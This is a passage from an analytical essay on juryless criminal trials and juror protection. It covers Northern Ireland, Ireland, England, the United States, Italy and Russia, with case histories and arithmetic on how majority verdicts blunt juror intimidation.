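Intimidation of witnesses is also weaker evidence that jurors would be intimidated than it was in 1972. The defendant usually knows a witness's name, and the witness often lives nearby. The 2007 Act stopped the disclosure of jurors' names and addresses, a precaution that the Diplock Commission had left out of its paragraphs on juries. Most certificates also seem to rest on who the defendant is or knows. On average, the Director relied on the first condition, a link to a member or former member, in 93 per cent of cases a year. The Director relied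 on the third, an attempt to prejudice the investigation or prosecution, in only 6 per cent, and in nine of the 18 years did not rely on it at all. However, the Director needs only one condition and may not always look for others.

A working group of lawyers, police and court officials tried to compensate for the lack of direct evidence by choosing five indicators for ministers to consult. One was the security services' assessment of the threat to jurors, which is not public. The other four were the levels of paramilitary activity and intimidation, and the use of terrorism laws and juryless trials. The published list includes no thresholds, so no result obliges a minister to end the measure.

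On some of these measures, Northern Ireland is much safer than when the Act began. Police recorded 47 shootings and 21 bombings in 2007, and 17 shootings and 6 bombings in 2024. Other measures have barely changed, and 2007 was a quiet year to compare against, since there were 90 bombings in 2010. Benn's stated reason was that the security situation had not changed enough "over the last two years". If each decision is based only on the change since the previous one, slow improvement may never count as enough.

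The government also relied on a doubtful figure. Its discussion of paramilitary control cites 212 households made homeless by paramilitary intimidation in 2022/23, but the annex to the same document gives 212 as the total for all kinds of intimidation, including racial abuse and anti-social behaviour.

One way to test whether juries could hear these cases, without putting new jurors at risk, is to look at the requests the Director has refused. There have been 29 since 2007, and any of those cases that went to trial in the Crown Court presumably had a jury, even though police or prosecutors had asked for a judge alone. If the jurors came to no harm and returned believable verdicts, that would be some evidence that juries can hear such cases. The Northern Ireland Office did not report what happened in those trials.

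### When the jury is the danger

The Diplock Commission's old worry about biased jurors has returned in trials over killings from the 1970s, some of whose defendants are former soldiers.

In June 1974 an army patrol in County Tyrone chased a young man, John Paul Cunningham, into a field. He had the mental age of a child between six and ten, and soldiers shot him dead as he ran towards his home. A later police inquiry concluded that he was unarmed and no threat to anyone. The patrol's commander, Dennis Hutchings, was eventually charged with attempted murder. In April 2016 the Director issued a certificate for a trial without a jury, but did not tell Hutchings, who found out more than a year later. He wanted a jury and took the case to the UK Supreme Court.

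The UK Supreme Court ruled against Hutchings in *In the matter of an application by Dennis Hutchings for Judicial Review* (2019). Lord Kerr wrote for all five judges that the fourth condition covered a soldier who shot someone he suspected of belonging to the IRA, since the IRA was politically hostile to British rule. The Director could rely on unverified intelligence or general experience, and the decision would often be "instinctual". A court could not review the decision in the usual way, and Hutchings had no right to see the material or to comment before the Director decided.

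In the Hutchings case, the prosecution accepted that nobody feared jury tampering, but the Director feared a partisan verdict. Kerr agreed that "tribal loyalties" were hard to detect and that most people would deny having them. He thought the fundamental right was to a fair trial, which a jury would endanger in some cases. The court also had to consider victims and the public, so the defendant's preference for a jury could not settle the matter. Hutchings died in October 2021 during his trial, so there was no verdict.

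The evidence of juror bias is as weak as the evidence of intimidation. The law forbids anyone to ask jurors about their deliberations, so Kerr relied mainly on what experienced judges had said in earlier cases. In one of these, which concerned an inquest, the judges wanted the risk of a biased juror reduced to "a remote or fanciful possibility". Hardly any jury could meet that standard in a case about soldiers shooting a civilian. Objectors in 2025 pointed out that Catholics and Protestants are now close to equal in number and that more people identify with neither side. A mixed jury can still split between Catholics and Protestants, however.

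If the only aim were to protect defendants from hostile jurors, the law could let them choose trial by a judge alone. Hutchings could then have had the jury he asked for. But giving defendants that choice would not help a victim's family who feared that jurors would favour the defendant.

Soldier F's trial in 2025 is probably the best argument for a judge sitting alone. On 30 January 1972, known as Bloody Sunday, paratroopers shot dead 13 people at a civil rights march in Londonderry. F, a former paratrooper whose name the court withheld, stood trial for two of the murders and five attempted murders. According to the Judicial Communications Office's summary of the judgment, *Court Finds Soldier F Not Guilty* (2025), Judge Lynch found that F's group had opened fire on unarmed civilians when they had no need to defend themselves, and said that those responsible "should hang their heads in shame".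 But the only evidence that F had fired, or had meant to help those who did, came from old statements by two fellow soldiers. Both were accomplices by the prosecution's own account, both had lied on oath to public inquiries, and the defence could not cross-examine either. Lynch acquitted F on every count.

Lynch gave reasons for the acquittal, although the Act did not require him to. He explained to the families that he believed their account of the killings and why that was not enough to convict F. A jury that acquitted F would have given no reasons, and many people would have assumed that it had taken sides. Jurors appalled by the killings might instead have convicted F for what the group did. We cannot know what a jury would have done, so the case supports juryless trial mainly by showing that people can examine how a judge reached a verdict.

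Losing a jury also exposes defendants to delay. Jonathan Hall, the current Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, refused to support the 2025 renewal unless the government dealt with the problem. His *Response to Non-Jury Trials Consultation* (2024) describes a trial in which the prosecution finished its case in October 2022 and the judge acquitted the two remaining defendants in March 2024. Hall thought it inconceivable that a court would have kept a jury waiting so long. The Northern Ireland Office replied that running the courts was a matter for the devolved government.

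### The Special Criminal Court

The Republic of Ireland removed juries from terrorist trials slightly earlier than Northern Ireland did. Its constitution guarantees a jury for serious charges but makes an exception for special courts. Under the Offences against the State Act 1939, the government can set these up by proclaiming that the ordinary courts are inadequate to secure justice and public order. The government issued the current proclamation in May 1972, and no later government has withdrawn it. Three judges sit in the Special Criminal Court and decide by majority. Some offences go there automatically, and the Irish Director of Public Prosecutions can send others, so the Republic combines exclusion by offence with exclusion by certificate.

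The Irish prosecutor does not have to explain these decisions either. In 2001 the United Nations Human Rights Committee found that Ireland had breached the right to equality before the law by trying Joseph Kavanagh in the Special Criminal Court without giving reasons for treating him differently from other defendants. The finding did not bind the Irish courts, and the system continued.

The 1972 proclamation has no expiry date, whereas the Northern Irish certificates lapse every two years unless Parliament acts, yet both are still in force. That suggests an expiry clause does little on its own when the threat has no agreed end point and the officials who advise on renewal prefer to keep the power. As the IRA's campaign ended, legislators also extended the Republic's court to organised crime. In August 2026 it was due to hear the case of Daniel Kinahan, a Dubliner, after his extradition, according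 to The Irish Times' *Why is Daniel Kinahan facing a nonjury trial?* (2026).

In 2023, a review group unanimously recommended repealing the Offences against the State Acts but split four to two on what should replace them, Irish Legal News reports. The majority wanted a new, standing juryless court, while the other two thought juryless trials could be held when necessary without one. The government has accepted the majority's view and is working on legislation, and says it will keep renewing the existing Acts until the reform is ready. Because the new court would be permanent, a future government that wanted juries back in these cases would have to persuade parliament to change the law, whereas today it could simply withdraw the proclamation.

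## Can threatened jurors be protected instead of replaced?

Ministers renewed Northern Ireland's juryless trials because they thought paramilitaries would still frighten jurors. A state that expects threats can instead keep the jury and make threats less effective. It can lower the number of votes needed to convict, keep jurors anonymous, guard them, move the trial or have substitutes ready. How well this works depends largely on how many jurors would give in to threats.

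### How many frightened jurors it takes

Suppose all 12 jurors would convict on the evidence if nobody threatened them, and that threats give each juror an independent 5 per cent chance of voting "not guilty". If the verdict has to be unanimous, one such vote blocks the conviction. The chance that all 12 still vote to convict is 0.95¹², or about 0.54, so threats block a conviction about 46 per cent of the time.

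Under the English rule of ten votes to two, it takes three frightened jurors to block a conviction. The chance that nobody gives way is still 0.540. The chance that exactly one does is 12 × 0.05 × 0.95¹¹, or 0.341, since it could be any of the 12. The chance that exactly two do is 66 × 0.05² × 0.95¹⁰, or 0.099, because 12 jurors can form 66 different pairs. These chances add up to 0.98, so threats block a conviction only 2 per cent of the time.

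| Chance that each juror gives way | Conviction blocked, unanimity | Conviction blocked, 10–2 majority |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 2% |
| 10% | 72% | 11% |
| 20% | 93% | 44% |
| 30% | 99% | 75% |

When threats block a conviction, the result is usually a hung jury, because an acquittal also takes ten votes. Even if each juror has a 30 per cent chance of giving way, ten or more jurors would do so in only about one trial in 5,000. Acquittal becomes more likely than not only when that chance is close to 80 per cent. Prosecutors can try again after a hung jury, so the people making threats have to succeed repeatedly. Hung juries still help them, because each retrial costs money and witnesses forget, die or lose their nerve.

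The weak point of this arithmetic is the assumption that jurors give way independently, because threats usually reach them together or spread from one to the rest. In a 2023 Birmingham fraud trial, described in the Court of Appeal's *R v Mohammad & Ors* (2024), two people approached the same juror on consecutive days. He told several fellow jurors before deliberations began, and the whole jury learned the details while deliberating.

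Suppose instead that a gang manages to reach the jury in one trial out of six, and that each juror then gives way with a probability of 30 per cent. The average risk per juror is still 5 per cent, but threats now block a conviction in 16 per cent of trials under unanimity and 12 per cent under the majority rule, so majority verdicts lose most of their advantage. They protect well against one bribed or frightened juror but poorly against an organisation that can reach the whole panel. If all the jurors gave way together, they would acquit, and an acquittal is final.

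Northern Ireland's parliament passed an Act on majority verdicts in 1971, four years after England's Act, so Northern Ireland probably had them by 1972. If so, juries could already outvote two frightened members when the Diplock Commission considered the problem. Majority verdicts would have done little about the Commission's other fear, a mostly Protestant jury that wanted to acquit a Loyalist.

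### Anonymous juries

Verdicts in American federal courts must be unanimous, so the other jurors cannot outvote a frightened one. The courts have relied more on hiding who the jurors are. In 1977 a federal judge in New York was preparing to try Leroy "Nicky" Barnes, a major drug dealer, and a group of co-defendants. Without a request from the lawyers, he withheld the potential jurors' names and addresses and barred questions about their ethnic and religious backgrounds. The Second Circuit upheld the convictions in *United States of America v. Leroy Barnes* (1979), where the majority reasoned that jurors who feared for their families could not judge freely. The Supreme Court declined to take the case.

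Judge Meskill dissented in *United States v. Barnes* and would have reversed the convictions, because the defence did not know the jurors' identities or backgrounds and so had little basis for choosing whom to reject. Meskill also feared how later courts would use the decision. Within a few years prosecutors were asking for further measures. In *U.S. v. Coonan*, a 1987 New York case, they asked the court to hide jurors' workplaces as well, keep jurors together during breaks and have federal marshals take them to lunch as a group. Courts still use anonymous juries, and the Second Circuit's *United States of America v. Anthony Pica* (2012) concerns a racketeering conviction by one.

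The main objection to juror anonymity is that it suggests guilt. Jurors who learn that the court is hiding their names will probably conclude that it is hiding them from the defendant. Defendants in the 1983 case *United States v. Shakur* argued that anonymous jury selection compromised their right to a fair trial and prevented their lawyers from choosing a jury properly.

Judges try to counter the suspicion by giving the jury a harmless explanation. In the trial of Nicodemo Scarfo, a Philadelphia mafia boss, the judge told jurors that outsiders might have tried to "muddy up the waters". He added that "there was never the slightest reality" to any feeling of insecurity, according to the Third Circuit's *United States of America v. Nicodemo Scarfo* (1988). Jurors in a mafia trial probably did not take this entirely at face value.

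Wertheim (1986), in *Anonymous Juries*, thought the objection that anonymity undermines the presumption of innocence rested on dubious assumptions about how jurors think, and that other accepted practices undermined that presumption more. Comparing conviction rates would not settle the question, because judges order anonymity mainly in organised crime cases, where the evidence may be unusually strong or weak for reasons unrelated to the jury. Judges have treated anonymity as a serious step. In a 1990 ruling, Spatt, a federal trial judge, called it a "drastic remedy".

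Gauthier's report, also called *Anonymous Juries* and written for a press freedom organisation, includes a different complaint. One critic says that trial by one's peers means trial by a community in which the defendant and the jurors know each other. This resembles Chief Justice Vaughan's argument from local knowledge and has the same problem, which is that randomly chosen jurors in a large city are strangers to the defendant whether or not the court publishes their names.

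Anonymity also doesn't stop a juror from offering to sell his vote. When John Gotti, a New York mafia boss, went on trial in 1986, the court kept the jurors' names secret. One juror, George Pape, sought out Gotti's associates and sold them his vote, and the jury acquitted Gotti in 1987. Hiding the jurors' names wouldn't have helped much in Birmingham either, because one of the men who approached the juror there knew him well and the juror had seen the other before.

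### Hotels and distant courts

Sequestered jurors live in a hotel, away from their families and the news, until they reach a verdict. American courts have mostly used sequestration to shield jurors from publicity. The jurors in O. J. Simpson's murder trial in 1995 were sequestered for more than eight months, and the judge had to replace ten of them. Sequestration doesn't fully protect jurors against threats, because their families are still at home.

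Moving the trial is cheaper and works best when a gang's reach is local. In 2008 English prosecutors wanted to move a case out of the north-east because of the danger of jury tampering, and by 2010 it was before a judge in Sheffield. The Diplock Commission reported that prosecutors in Northern Ireland had moved trials too. Northern Ireland is so small, though, that there may be no venue far enough away.

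### Section 44 and the Heathrow robbery

Section 44 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 allows prosecutors to apply for a trial by a judge alone. The judge has to grant the application if sure, to the criminal standard of proof, of two things:

1. There is evidence of a real and present danger that someone will tamper with the jury.
2. Even with every reasonable precaution, including police protection, tampering is so likely that the interests of justice make a juryless trial necessary.

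Tampering includes approaches to a juror's family or friends and threats to property, according to the *Criminal Justice Act 2003 Explanatory Notes* (2003). The second condition distinguishes section 44 from the Northern Irish schemes, because it requires a court to consider protecting the jury before removing it. Ministers thought this standard too demanding for what the Northern Ireland Office called Northern Ireland's "unique terrorist situation", and wrote a looser test into the 2007 Act.

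The evidence that England needed the power came largely from statements by police and ministers. In 2002 a senior London officer called tampering a major problem, but *Twelve good men true*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, reports only that tampering had "supposedly" increased.

The first English trial under section 44 followed an armed robbery at a Heathrow cargo warehouse in February 2004. The robbers tied up 16 members of staff, fired at one who tried to escape and took £1.75 million. John Twomey, whom police regarded as the ringleader, went through three trials without a verdict before a judge tried him alone. The European Court of Human Rights later set out what happened:

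- At the first trial, in 2005, Twomey fell ill and dropped out of the case. The jury acquitted two of the other defendants and could not agree on the remaining four.
- At the second, in 2007, the jury had shrunk to ten after six months. The jurors told the judge that they had reached "a very strong majority decision", and he indicated that it was likely to go against the defendants. Before he would accept a majority verdict, one juror refused to come back. The other nine could return only a unanimous verdict, and they did not reach one.
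- At the third, in December 2008, prosecutors told the judge in a closed hearing that someone was approaching two jurors, and he discharged the jury. The defence never saw the evidence.

Only the third trial ended because of alleged tampering. The second would probably have ended in convictions if the court had had one or two spare jurors.

Mr Justice Calvert-Smith then had to decide what kind of trial should come next. He agreed that a new jury would be in real danger, but he thought the police could protect it. He considered two protection packages for a trial expected to last six months. One needed at least 82 officers and about £6 million, and the other at least 32 officers and £1.5 million. In June 2009 the Court of Appeal overruled him because it thought these measures would not be enough, especially if someone put pressure on jurors through their families, and would be unfair to the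 jurors.

Spiked's *‘Twelve angry men’ are better than one judge* (2010), an opinion piece in an online magazine, replied that keeping the jury was well worth the inconvenience and expense. It had a point about the expense. The Independent's *Trials cost 14 times the Heathrow robbery haul* puts the final bill for the whole affair at £25 million or more, and even the expensive protection package would have cost a fraction of that. The burden on the jurors is a stronger argument against protection, because they had not chosen to be there and would have lived under guard for half a year.

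The trial took 11 weeks (Hughes 2010, *Armed raiders jailed after trial without jury*). The judge, who had not seen the secret evidence of tampering, convicted all four defendants and sentenced Twomey to 20 years and six months. The European court rejected the complaint about the secrecy, partly because the secret evidence had no bearing on anyone's guilt.

### A last resort

After the Heathrow case, the Court of Appeal overturned two further orders for juryless trials in 2010, the Law Gazette reported. In one case, the defendants were accused of conspiring to pervert the course of justice, and the danger of tampering was real. The trial judge in Sheffield had considered fairly modest protection: anonymous jurors, a bus to and from court, and a courtroom where the public gallery could not see them. He rejected this because he thought the jurors would notice it and then be unable to think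 fairly about defendants accused of involvement in tampering.

This is the American objection to anonymous juries, used as a reason for having no jury. In *J, S, M v R* (2010), the Court of Appeal did not accept it. The trial would take only two weeks, and the judges were confident that a properly directed jury could cope. They said a trial without a jury "must remain the decision of last resort". Protection would go too far, for example, if police were at jurors' homes day and night or accompanied them everywhere.

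Judges have more often used section 46 of the same Act, which applies when tampering comes to light during a trial. Judges who discharge a jury can finish the trial alone if they are sure that someone tampered with the jury and think it fair to continue. The Court of Appeal expects them to do so except in unusual circumstances, even if the jury has begun to deliberate. In 2011 a judge discharged the jury trying Bianca Guthrie and three others for £112,000 of housing and council tax benefit fraud, after a friend of Guthrie's sister allegedly contacted a juror. The judge convicted all four. In Leeds in 2017 people offered jurors cash as they left court, and a judge convicted three men over a staged car crash in which a woman died.

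No official total seems to exist. *Judge-only Crown Court trials* (Kervick, 2017), a law firm's note, counted two uses of the powers but omitted the Guthrie trial. Appeal judgments and press reports show at least six English cases between 2010 and 2024, of which only the Heathrow trial began without a jury. The Northern Ireland Office reported no trials under the 2003 Act in the three years before December 2024, and 28 under the 2007 Act. The zero must exclude either England or trials that a judge took over midway, because the Birmingham judge had permission to continue alone from January 2024. By any of these counts, requiring proof and a failed attempt to find adequate protection has kept the exception very rare.

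The Birmingham case also exposes a weakness of section 46. The judge discharged the jurors because he thought their reaction to the approaches would make any conviction unsafe, so he evidently feared that they might turn against the defendants. Four defendants then asked for a new jury. Another, whose cousin had apparently made one of the approaches, wanted the judge to continue alone, and the judge did. The Court of Appeal held that it did not matter whether any defendant was behind the tampering. This rule spares the court a difficult inquiry, but it means that an outsider, or one defendant who prefers a judge, can deprive everyone else on trial of a jury.

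### The Red Brigades trial in Turin

Italy faced a much more violent threat and kept its lay judges. An Italian court of assize, which tries the most serious crimes, has two professional judges and six citizens. A tie means acquittal, so four of the eight votes are enough to block a conviction. If the two professionals hold firm, four of the six citizens have to give way. If each citizen has a 30 per cent chance of giving way, a conviction is blocked about 7 per cent of the time, against 75 per cent under the English majority rule. In Turin, though, the court could not find six citizens willing to sit.

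On 17 May 1976, forty-six people went on trial accused of belonging to the founding core of the Red Brigades, a left-wing armed group, or of helping the group. They called themselves political prisoners, refused to recognise the court and threatened to kill any lawyer who defended them. Three weeks later the group shot dead Francesco Coco, the chief prosecutor in Genoa. The court could not find enough lawyers or lay judges, and it postponed the trial for a year. The fullest account here is Hof's *Der Prozess gegen den „historischen Kern" der Brigate Rosse in Turin*.

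On 28 April 1977, days before the trial was due to resume, the Red Brigades killed Fulvio Croce, the 76-year-old head of the Turin bar association. Papa, who was involved in the trial, notes in *Il processo alle Brigate Rosse* that Croce was also one of the defence lawyers. Many citizens called for jury service then reported sick, and only four agreed to serve. On 3 May the presiding judge, Guido Barbaro, adjourned the case indefinitely and called it a defeat for the state.

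Some Italian politicians wanted to do what Britain had done in Northern Ireland. *Modifica della competenza della Corte d'assise* (Crollalanza, Abbadessa and colleagues, 1977), a one-article bill by six senators, would have changed the jurisdiction of the assize courts so that professional judges alone tried the crimes of subversive organisations. The senators said that this would leave constitutional principles untouched. Other right-wing politicians proposed abolishing lay judges or reducing their number. A parliamentary committee reported the objection that popular participation in justice was part of the constitution. That objection was not conclusive, because the constitution lets ordinary law decide which cases citizens take part in.

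The government mostly changed the conditions of service instead. A decree of 30 April 1977 suspended the time limits on pre-trial detention when a trial could not proceed for lack of lay judges or lawyers, so defendants could no longer hope to win release by frightening them away. But it also kept unconvicted people in prison longer because of what others had done. In February 1978 a second decree increased the number of lay judges a court could draw, let substitutes replace those who did not turn up, and raised lay judges' pay.

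The Communist Party and the trade unions held meetings in Turin and collected more than 150,000 signatures calling for the trial to go ahead. Public opinion had also hardened after the Red Brigades killed Carlo Casalegno, deputy editor of the Turin newspaper *La Stampa*, in November 1977. Casalegno had repeatedly argued that the trial should continue.

On 9 March 1978, 14 citizens and 19 lawyers appeared in court. The magazine *L'Espresso* ran a long article about the 14 citizens without naming them. On 16 March the Red Brigades kidnapped Aldo Moro, a former prime minister, and killed him in May. The trial continued in a heavily guarded building, with the main defendants behind bars and bulletproof glass. The panel deliberated for more than 100 hours, longer than any Italian court before it, and on 23 June 1978 it convicted 29 people and acquitted 16. The longest sentences were 15 years.

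The 16 acquittals suggest that the panel was neither too frightened to convict nor simply eager to please the government. Since the citizens deliberated in private with two professional judges, nobody can say how much of this was due to them. They were also not an ordinary random sample, because so many people had refused to serve that those who sat were the ones prepared to take the risk, and some may have felt strongly about terrorism. Protecting jurors this way keeps lay people in the court but makes the draw less random.

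### Substitutes in Palermo

Eight years later the Sicilian mafia went on trial in its home city, Palermo. The trial of 460 defendants opened on 10 February 1986 in a bunker courtroom that the state had built beside the Ucciardone prison (Dino 2026, *Maxiprocesso, quarant'anni dopo*). It was hard to find a professional judge to preside. Many made excuses, and Alfonso Giordano, who accepted, had spent most of his career in civil cases.

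The court had the usual six citizens, three men and three women. It also had a full set of substitutes, two professional judges and ten citizens, who followed the trial and could step in if a member fell ill, withdrew or died. The mafia therefore could not force a restart by removing one person, as the absence of a single juror in effect did at the second Heathrow trial. Substitutes are expensive because they have to sit through the whole trial, which in Palermo lasted until December 1987. The court then convicted more than 300 defendants and acquitted more than 100. According to Dovizio (2026), the trial established that the mafia was a structured organisation, not the Sicilian custom or state of mind that many people had thought it was.

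All-professional courts would not have ended the danger. The Red Brigades' victims connected with the Turin trial were a prosecutor, a lawyer and a journalist. In September 1988 the mafia murdered Antonino Saetta, a professional judge who was expected to preside over the Palermo appeal. The IRA also killed judges in Northern Ireland, including Rory Conaghan in 1974 and William Doyle in 1983. A judge sitting alone is easier to guard than 12 jurors and has chosen the job, but gunmen know who he is and have only one person to find.

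## How did Russia narrow jury trial without abolishing it?

The Russian government also argued that terrorists frightened jurors, but it did not try to protect the jurors. In December 2008 it removed juries from terrorism and treason trials nationwide. It never abolished jury trial, which the constitution mentions and which spread to lower courts in 2018. Much of the narrowing came from later laws and the habits of the higher courts. In 2025 those courts annulled the acquittals of four out of five people juries had cleared.

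### Juries return

Russia had juries from 1864 until the revolution of 1917. Their most famous verdict came in 1878, when a St Petersburg jury acquitted Vera Zasulich, who had shot and wounded the city's governor. In Soviet courts, two lay members sat beside a professional judge. According to Gurinskaya's *Trial by Jury in Russia*, they mostly lent legitimacy to the judge's decisions. After the Soviet Union collapsed, reformers wanted juries for every charge punishable by more than a year in prison.

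The 1993 law brought juries back only in regional courts, which try the gravest crimes, and at first only in five regions. Four more joined in 1994, nearly all the rest by 2003, and Chechnya in 2010. Money was short, and judges and prosecutors gave the idea little support. A defendant had to ask for a jury, and its twelve members decided the verdict. The constitution adopted in December 1993 promised a jury to people facing the death penalty for especially grave crimes against life, and left ordinary laws to decide who else could have one.

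In 2013 Russian juries acquitted 194 defendants and convicted 765, an acquittal rate of 20 per cent. Judges acquitted fewer than 1 per cent. The two rates are not directly comparable, because judges and juries tried different crimes and because in more than two thirds of the judges' cases the defendant had pleaded guilty in return for a lighter sentence. Without those guilty pleas the judges' rate was 4.2 per cent, so juries acquitted about five times as often.

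Even so, Russian judges very rarely acquit. Russian courts of all kinds acquitted 1,800 people in 2024 and convicted 543,000, according to Interfax's *Russian courts acquitted 1,800, convicted 543,000 defendants in 2024*. A lawyer quoted in Caucasian Knot's *Russian CC not to return juries on terror cases, experts say* (2010) said the system treats an acquittal as a defect in the investigation. Judges interviewed for a study that Gurinskaya cites thought juries got in the way of justice and disliked having no influence over the verdict.

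### The law of December 2008

Law No. 321-FZ sent nine crimes to panels of three professional judges instead of juries: terrorist acts, hostage-taking, organising or joining an illegal armed group, mass riot, high treason, espionage, violent seizure of power, armed mutiny and sabotage. It excluded juries by offence, as in Northern Ireland in 1973. Deputies who had worked for the interior ministry or the Federal Security Service (FSB) sponsored the bill, which reached the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, on 10 November 2008. President Dmitry Medvedev signed it on 30 December.

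The note attached to the bill gave no specific reason for it. The Duma's security committee later justified the bill by saying that juries in southern Russia had begun to acquit more people accused of terrorism. Vasilyev, the committee's chairman, told deputies that 12 of 26 verdicts in Dagestan and Kabardino-Balkaria between 2005 and 2008 had been acquittals. Islamist armed groups were active in both of these North Caucasus republics. Vasilyev said that jurors there were often distant relatives of the defendant, and described several people who had taken part in terrorist crimes after a jury acquitted them. The law's supporters also complained of acquittals despite strong incriminating evidence, according to an Associated Press report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

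Vladimir Putin put more weight on jurors' fear. At a 2012 meeting with the presidential human rights council, he said the state could not yet protect jurors, so they would have a reason to acquit. He doubted that anyone at the meeting would want to convict a terrorist somewhere in the south and then leave the courtroom thinking about their family's safety.

### The Nalchik defendants

On 13 October 2005 gunmen attacked police and security buildings in Nalchik, the capital of Kabardino-Balkaria. About 140 people died, most of them attackers. Prosecutors charged 58 men in a single case. Many defendants said police had tortured them, and many asked for a jury.

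The 2008 law came into force before the court had seated a jury. Russian courts apply the procedural law in force at each step of a case, not the law in force at the time of the alleged crime, so the defendants lost the right to a jury more than three years after their arrest. Vasilyev had told journalists that deputies must act quickly because a case was pending in which terrorists might go free, though he gave no details. If he meant the Nalchik case, which fits that description, the legislature was changing the tribunal for particular defendants because it feared the verdict. That is harder to defend than a general rule for future cases.

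The trial opened in 2009 before three judges, who convicted the defendants in December 2014 and sentenced five of them to life. A jury could hardly have sat for that long, so the government had a practical argument for using judges in this case. But prosecutors had chosen to try 58 people together, and the lay judges in Palermo heard the cases of 460 defendants in under two years.

### Did the reasons hold up?

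Twelve acquittals in 26 verdicts is a rate of 46 per cent, more than double the national figure but lower than the 52 per cent at which Northern Ireland's juries acquitted in ordinary contested cases in 1983. That rate would be evidence of biased or frightened jurors only if the prosecution's evidence had been good, and Vasilyev's total could not show that. The Public Chamber, a state body meant to connect the government with civil society, objected at the time that the deputies had offered no data on unjustified acquittals or threats to jurors.

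Weak cases are at least as plausible an explanation for the acquittals. The lawyer who spoke to Caucasian Knot said that Russian investigators used torture in just such cases, and that an innocent person would say whatever the investigators wanted. A jury that suspected this would have good reason to acquit. The stories about acquitted men who returned to terrorism are worrying, but without knowing how many did not return, we can learn little from them about how reliable the juries were.

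The more basic problem with the argument from family ties is that relatives would be just as biased in a murder or kidnapping trial, yet the 2008 law left juries in place for both, even in Dagestan. Chechnya received its first juries about a year later. Family ties in the Caucasus also don't explain why a defendant in Moscow lost a jury, or why treason and espionage were on the list. Gurinskaya found that deputies gave almost no argument for including crimes against the state.

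Fear is a better reason, because armed groups in the region did kill people who worked for the state. Some deputies proposed narrower measures, such as suspending jury trials only during an emergency or moving a trial to another region, but parliament barely discussed them. Moving a trial would have dealt with the problem of relatives and, to some extent, the threats. The state later moved most terrorism trials out of local courts but did not bring back juries.

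Lists of potential jurors are also public in Russia. Municipalities must publish them in the press, and in July 2026 the Duma was about to consider a bill that would let them publish the lists on their websites (Орлов 2026, *Списки кандидатов в присяжные будут публиковаться в интернете*). A gang could not tell from a long list of candidates who was sitting in a particular trial, but a government worried about jurors' safety could begin by keeping candidates' names private.

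### The Constitutional Court and the death penalty

Five defendants challenged the law, and the Constitutional Court ruled against them on 19 April 2010 in Decision No. 8-P. One of them was Rasul Kudaev, a Nalchik defendant whom the United States had once held at Guantánamo Bay. He later received one of the five life sentences.

According to Orazaeva (2010), *Constitutional Court finds cancellation of juries compliant with Russian Constitution*, the court read the constitution as requiring a jury only for defendants who face the death penalty and letting parliament decide for everyone else. Because Russia had a moratorium on the death penalty, no defendant actually faced it, so parliament could take these crimes away from juries too.

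The history of the moratorium makes this reasoning rather circular. In 1999 the same court forbade death sentences because most regions did not yet have juries, so some defendants could not have had the jury that the constitution promised them. By late 2009 Chechnya was about to become the last region to get juries, and that reason would soon no longer apply, but the court kept the ban on other grounds. Five months later it reasoned that defendants on capital charges had no right to a jury, because the constitution guaranteed one only where courts could impose a death sentence and the ban prevented them from doing so.

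Besides relying on the text, the judges accepted that parliament must respect equality and justice when it changes who gets a jury, and held that the continuing terrorist threat justified this change. Two dissented. One, Judge Yaroslavtsev, called parliament's decision arbitrary and argued that the government's unhappiness with acquittals was not a constitutional reason to limit a right. He also thought that moving trials to another region would have solved the problem of biased jurors.

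The ruling covered only the crimes the five applicants were charged with. In 2012 the court extended its reasoning to mass riot, in a case that arose from a disturbance at a prison for young offenders. Judge Aranovsky dissented, arguing that a prison riot or a fight at a football match is very different from terrorism.

### Cuts for administrative reasons

The next three laws had little to do with terrorism.

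- Law No. 433-FZ of December 2010, in force from 2013, created a fuller system of appeals. To spare the Supreme Court the extra work, it moved some crimes from regional courts to district courts, which had no juries. Bribery, prison riot and crimes against justice were among them. This was a change of forum, and Gurinskaya found that neither the explanatory note nor the parliamentary debate mentioned juries.
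- Law No. 217-FZ of July 2013 denied a jury to defendants who could not receive death or life imprisonment even if the crime itself carried those sentences. Russian law exempts women, minors and men over 65, so a man accused of aggravated murder could have a jury and a woman accused of the same murder could not. The Supreme Court had proposed the law to reduce its workload and that of the regional courts.
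- Law No. 432-FZ of December 2013 removed juries from further sexual offences against children. The stated aim was to spare child victims from repeating their evidence in public. One sponsor, Irina Yarovaya, also said that most such trials ended in acquittal, but gave no figures.

In May 2014 the Constitutional Court unanimously upheld the July 2013 law as it applied to minors. The judges suggested minors were better off without a jury, because a conviction by professional judges can be appealed on the facts and a jury's verdict cannot. That is a real advantage, but the defendant in the case had asked for a jury and presumably understood the tradeoff. In February 2016 the court limited the law, ruling that women could not lose the right to a jury on this ground.

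Gurinskaya argues that the 2008 security law opened the way for the later cuts. Court rulings support this better than parliament's actions do. The 2014 ruling cited the 2010 one, extending to teenagers an argument that judges had first accepted for terrorism defendants. But the appeals reform would have put the same pressure on the Supreme Court's workload without the 2008 law, and its drafters may not have considered juries.

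### Six jurors in the district courts

In February 2016 Putin told a congress of judges that jury trial should reach the district courts. Parliament passed the necessary laws that year, and they took effect in June 2018. District courts could now hear cases with six jurors, while the regional courts' juries shrank from twelve to eight. TASS's *Russian parliament broadens practice of jury trials* lists the charges the bills covered. The most common were ordinary murder and fatal assault. The list also included aggravated crimes whose defendants could not receive a life sentence, and some of these defendants had lost their juries in 2013.

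The reform also removed one way for prosecutors to avoid a jury. Before 2018 only regional courts could seat juries, so a prosecutor could keep a killing before a district court judge by charging it as ordinary murder or as an assault that led to death. After 2018 defendants facing either charge had the right to a jury.

Ходжаева's *Суды с участием присяжных в 2018-2021 годах*, a statistical review from the European University at St Petersburg, found strong demand for juries among defendants in district courts and a high share of acquittals. It also found that higher courts annulled most of those acquittals, which it interpreted as resistance to the reform among judges. According to the analysis site Re: Russia, the first signs that the authorities were going back on the reform appeared in 2022.

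Courts heard just 643 cases with a jury in 2025, about 0.1 per cent of all criminal cases. In 2013, when only regional courts had juries, they heard 542.

### Acquittals that do not last

Prosecutors and victims in Russia can appeal a jury's acquittal. The higher court may not reconsider the facts and can annul the verdict only for a serious breach of procedure. If it does, a new jury usually hears the case from the beginning.

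Nikolai Timoshin, the deputy head of Russia's Supreme Court, gave the annual figures in October 2026, and РАПСИ, a legal news agency, reported them in *ВС хочет защитить оправдательные вердикты от отмены из‑за нарушений отбора присяжных* (2026). The figures count people, so a case with three acquitted defendants counts three times.

| Year | Share of jury acquittals annulled |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 72.5% |
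| 2022 | 65% |
| 2023 | 75.6% |
| 2024 | 70% |
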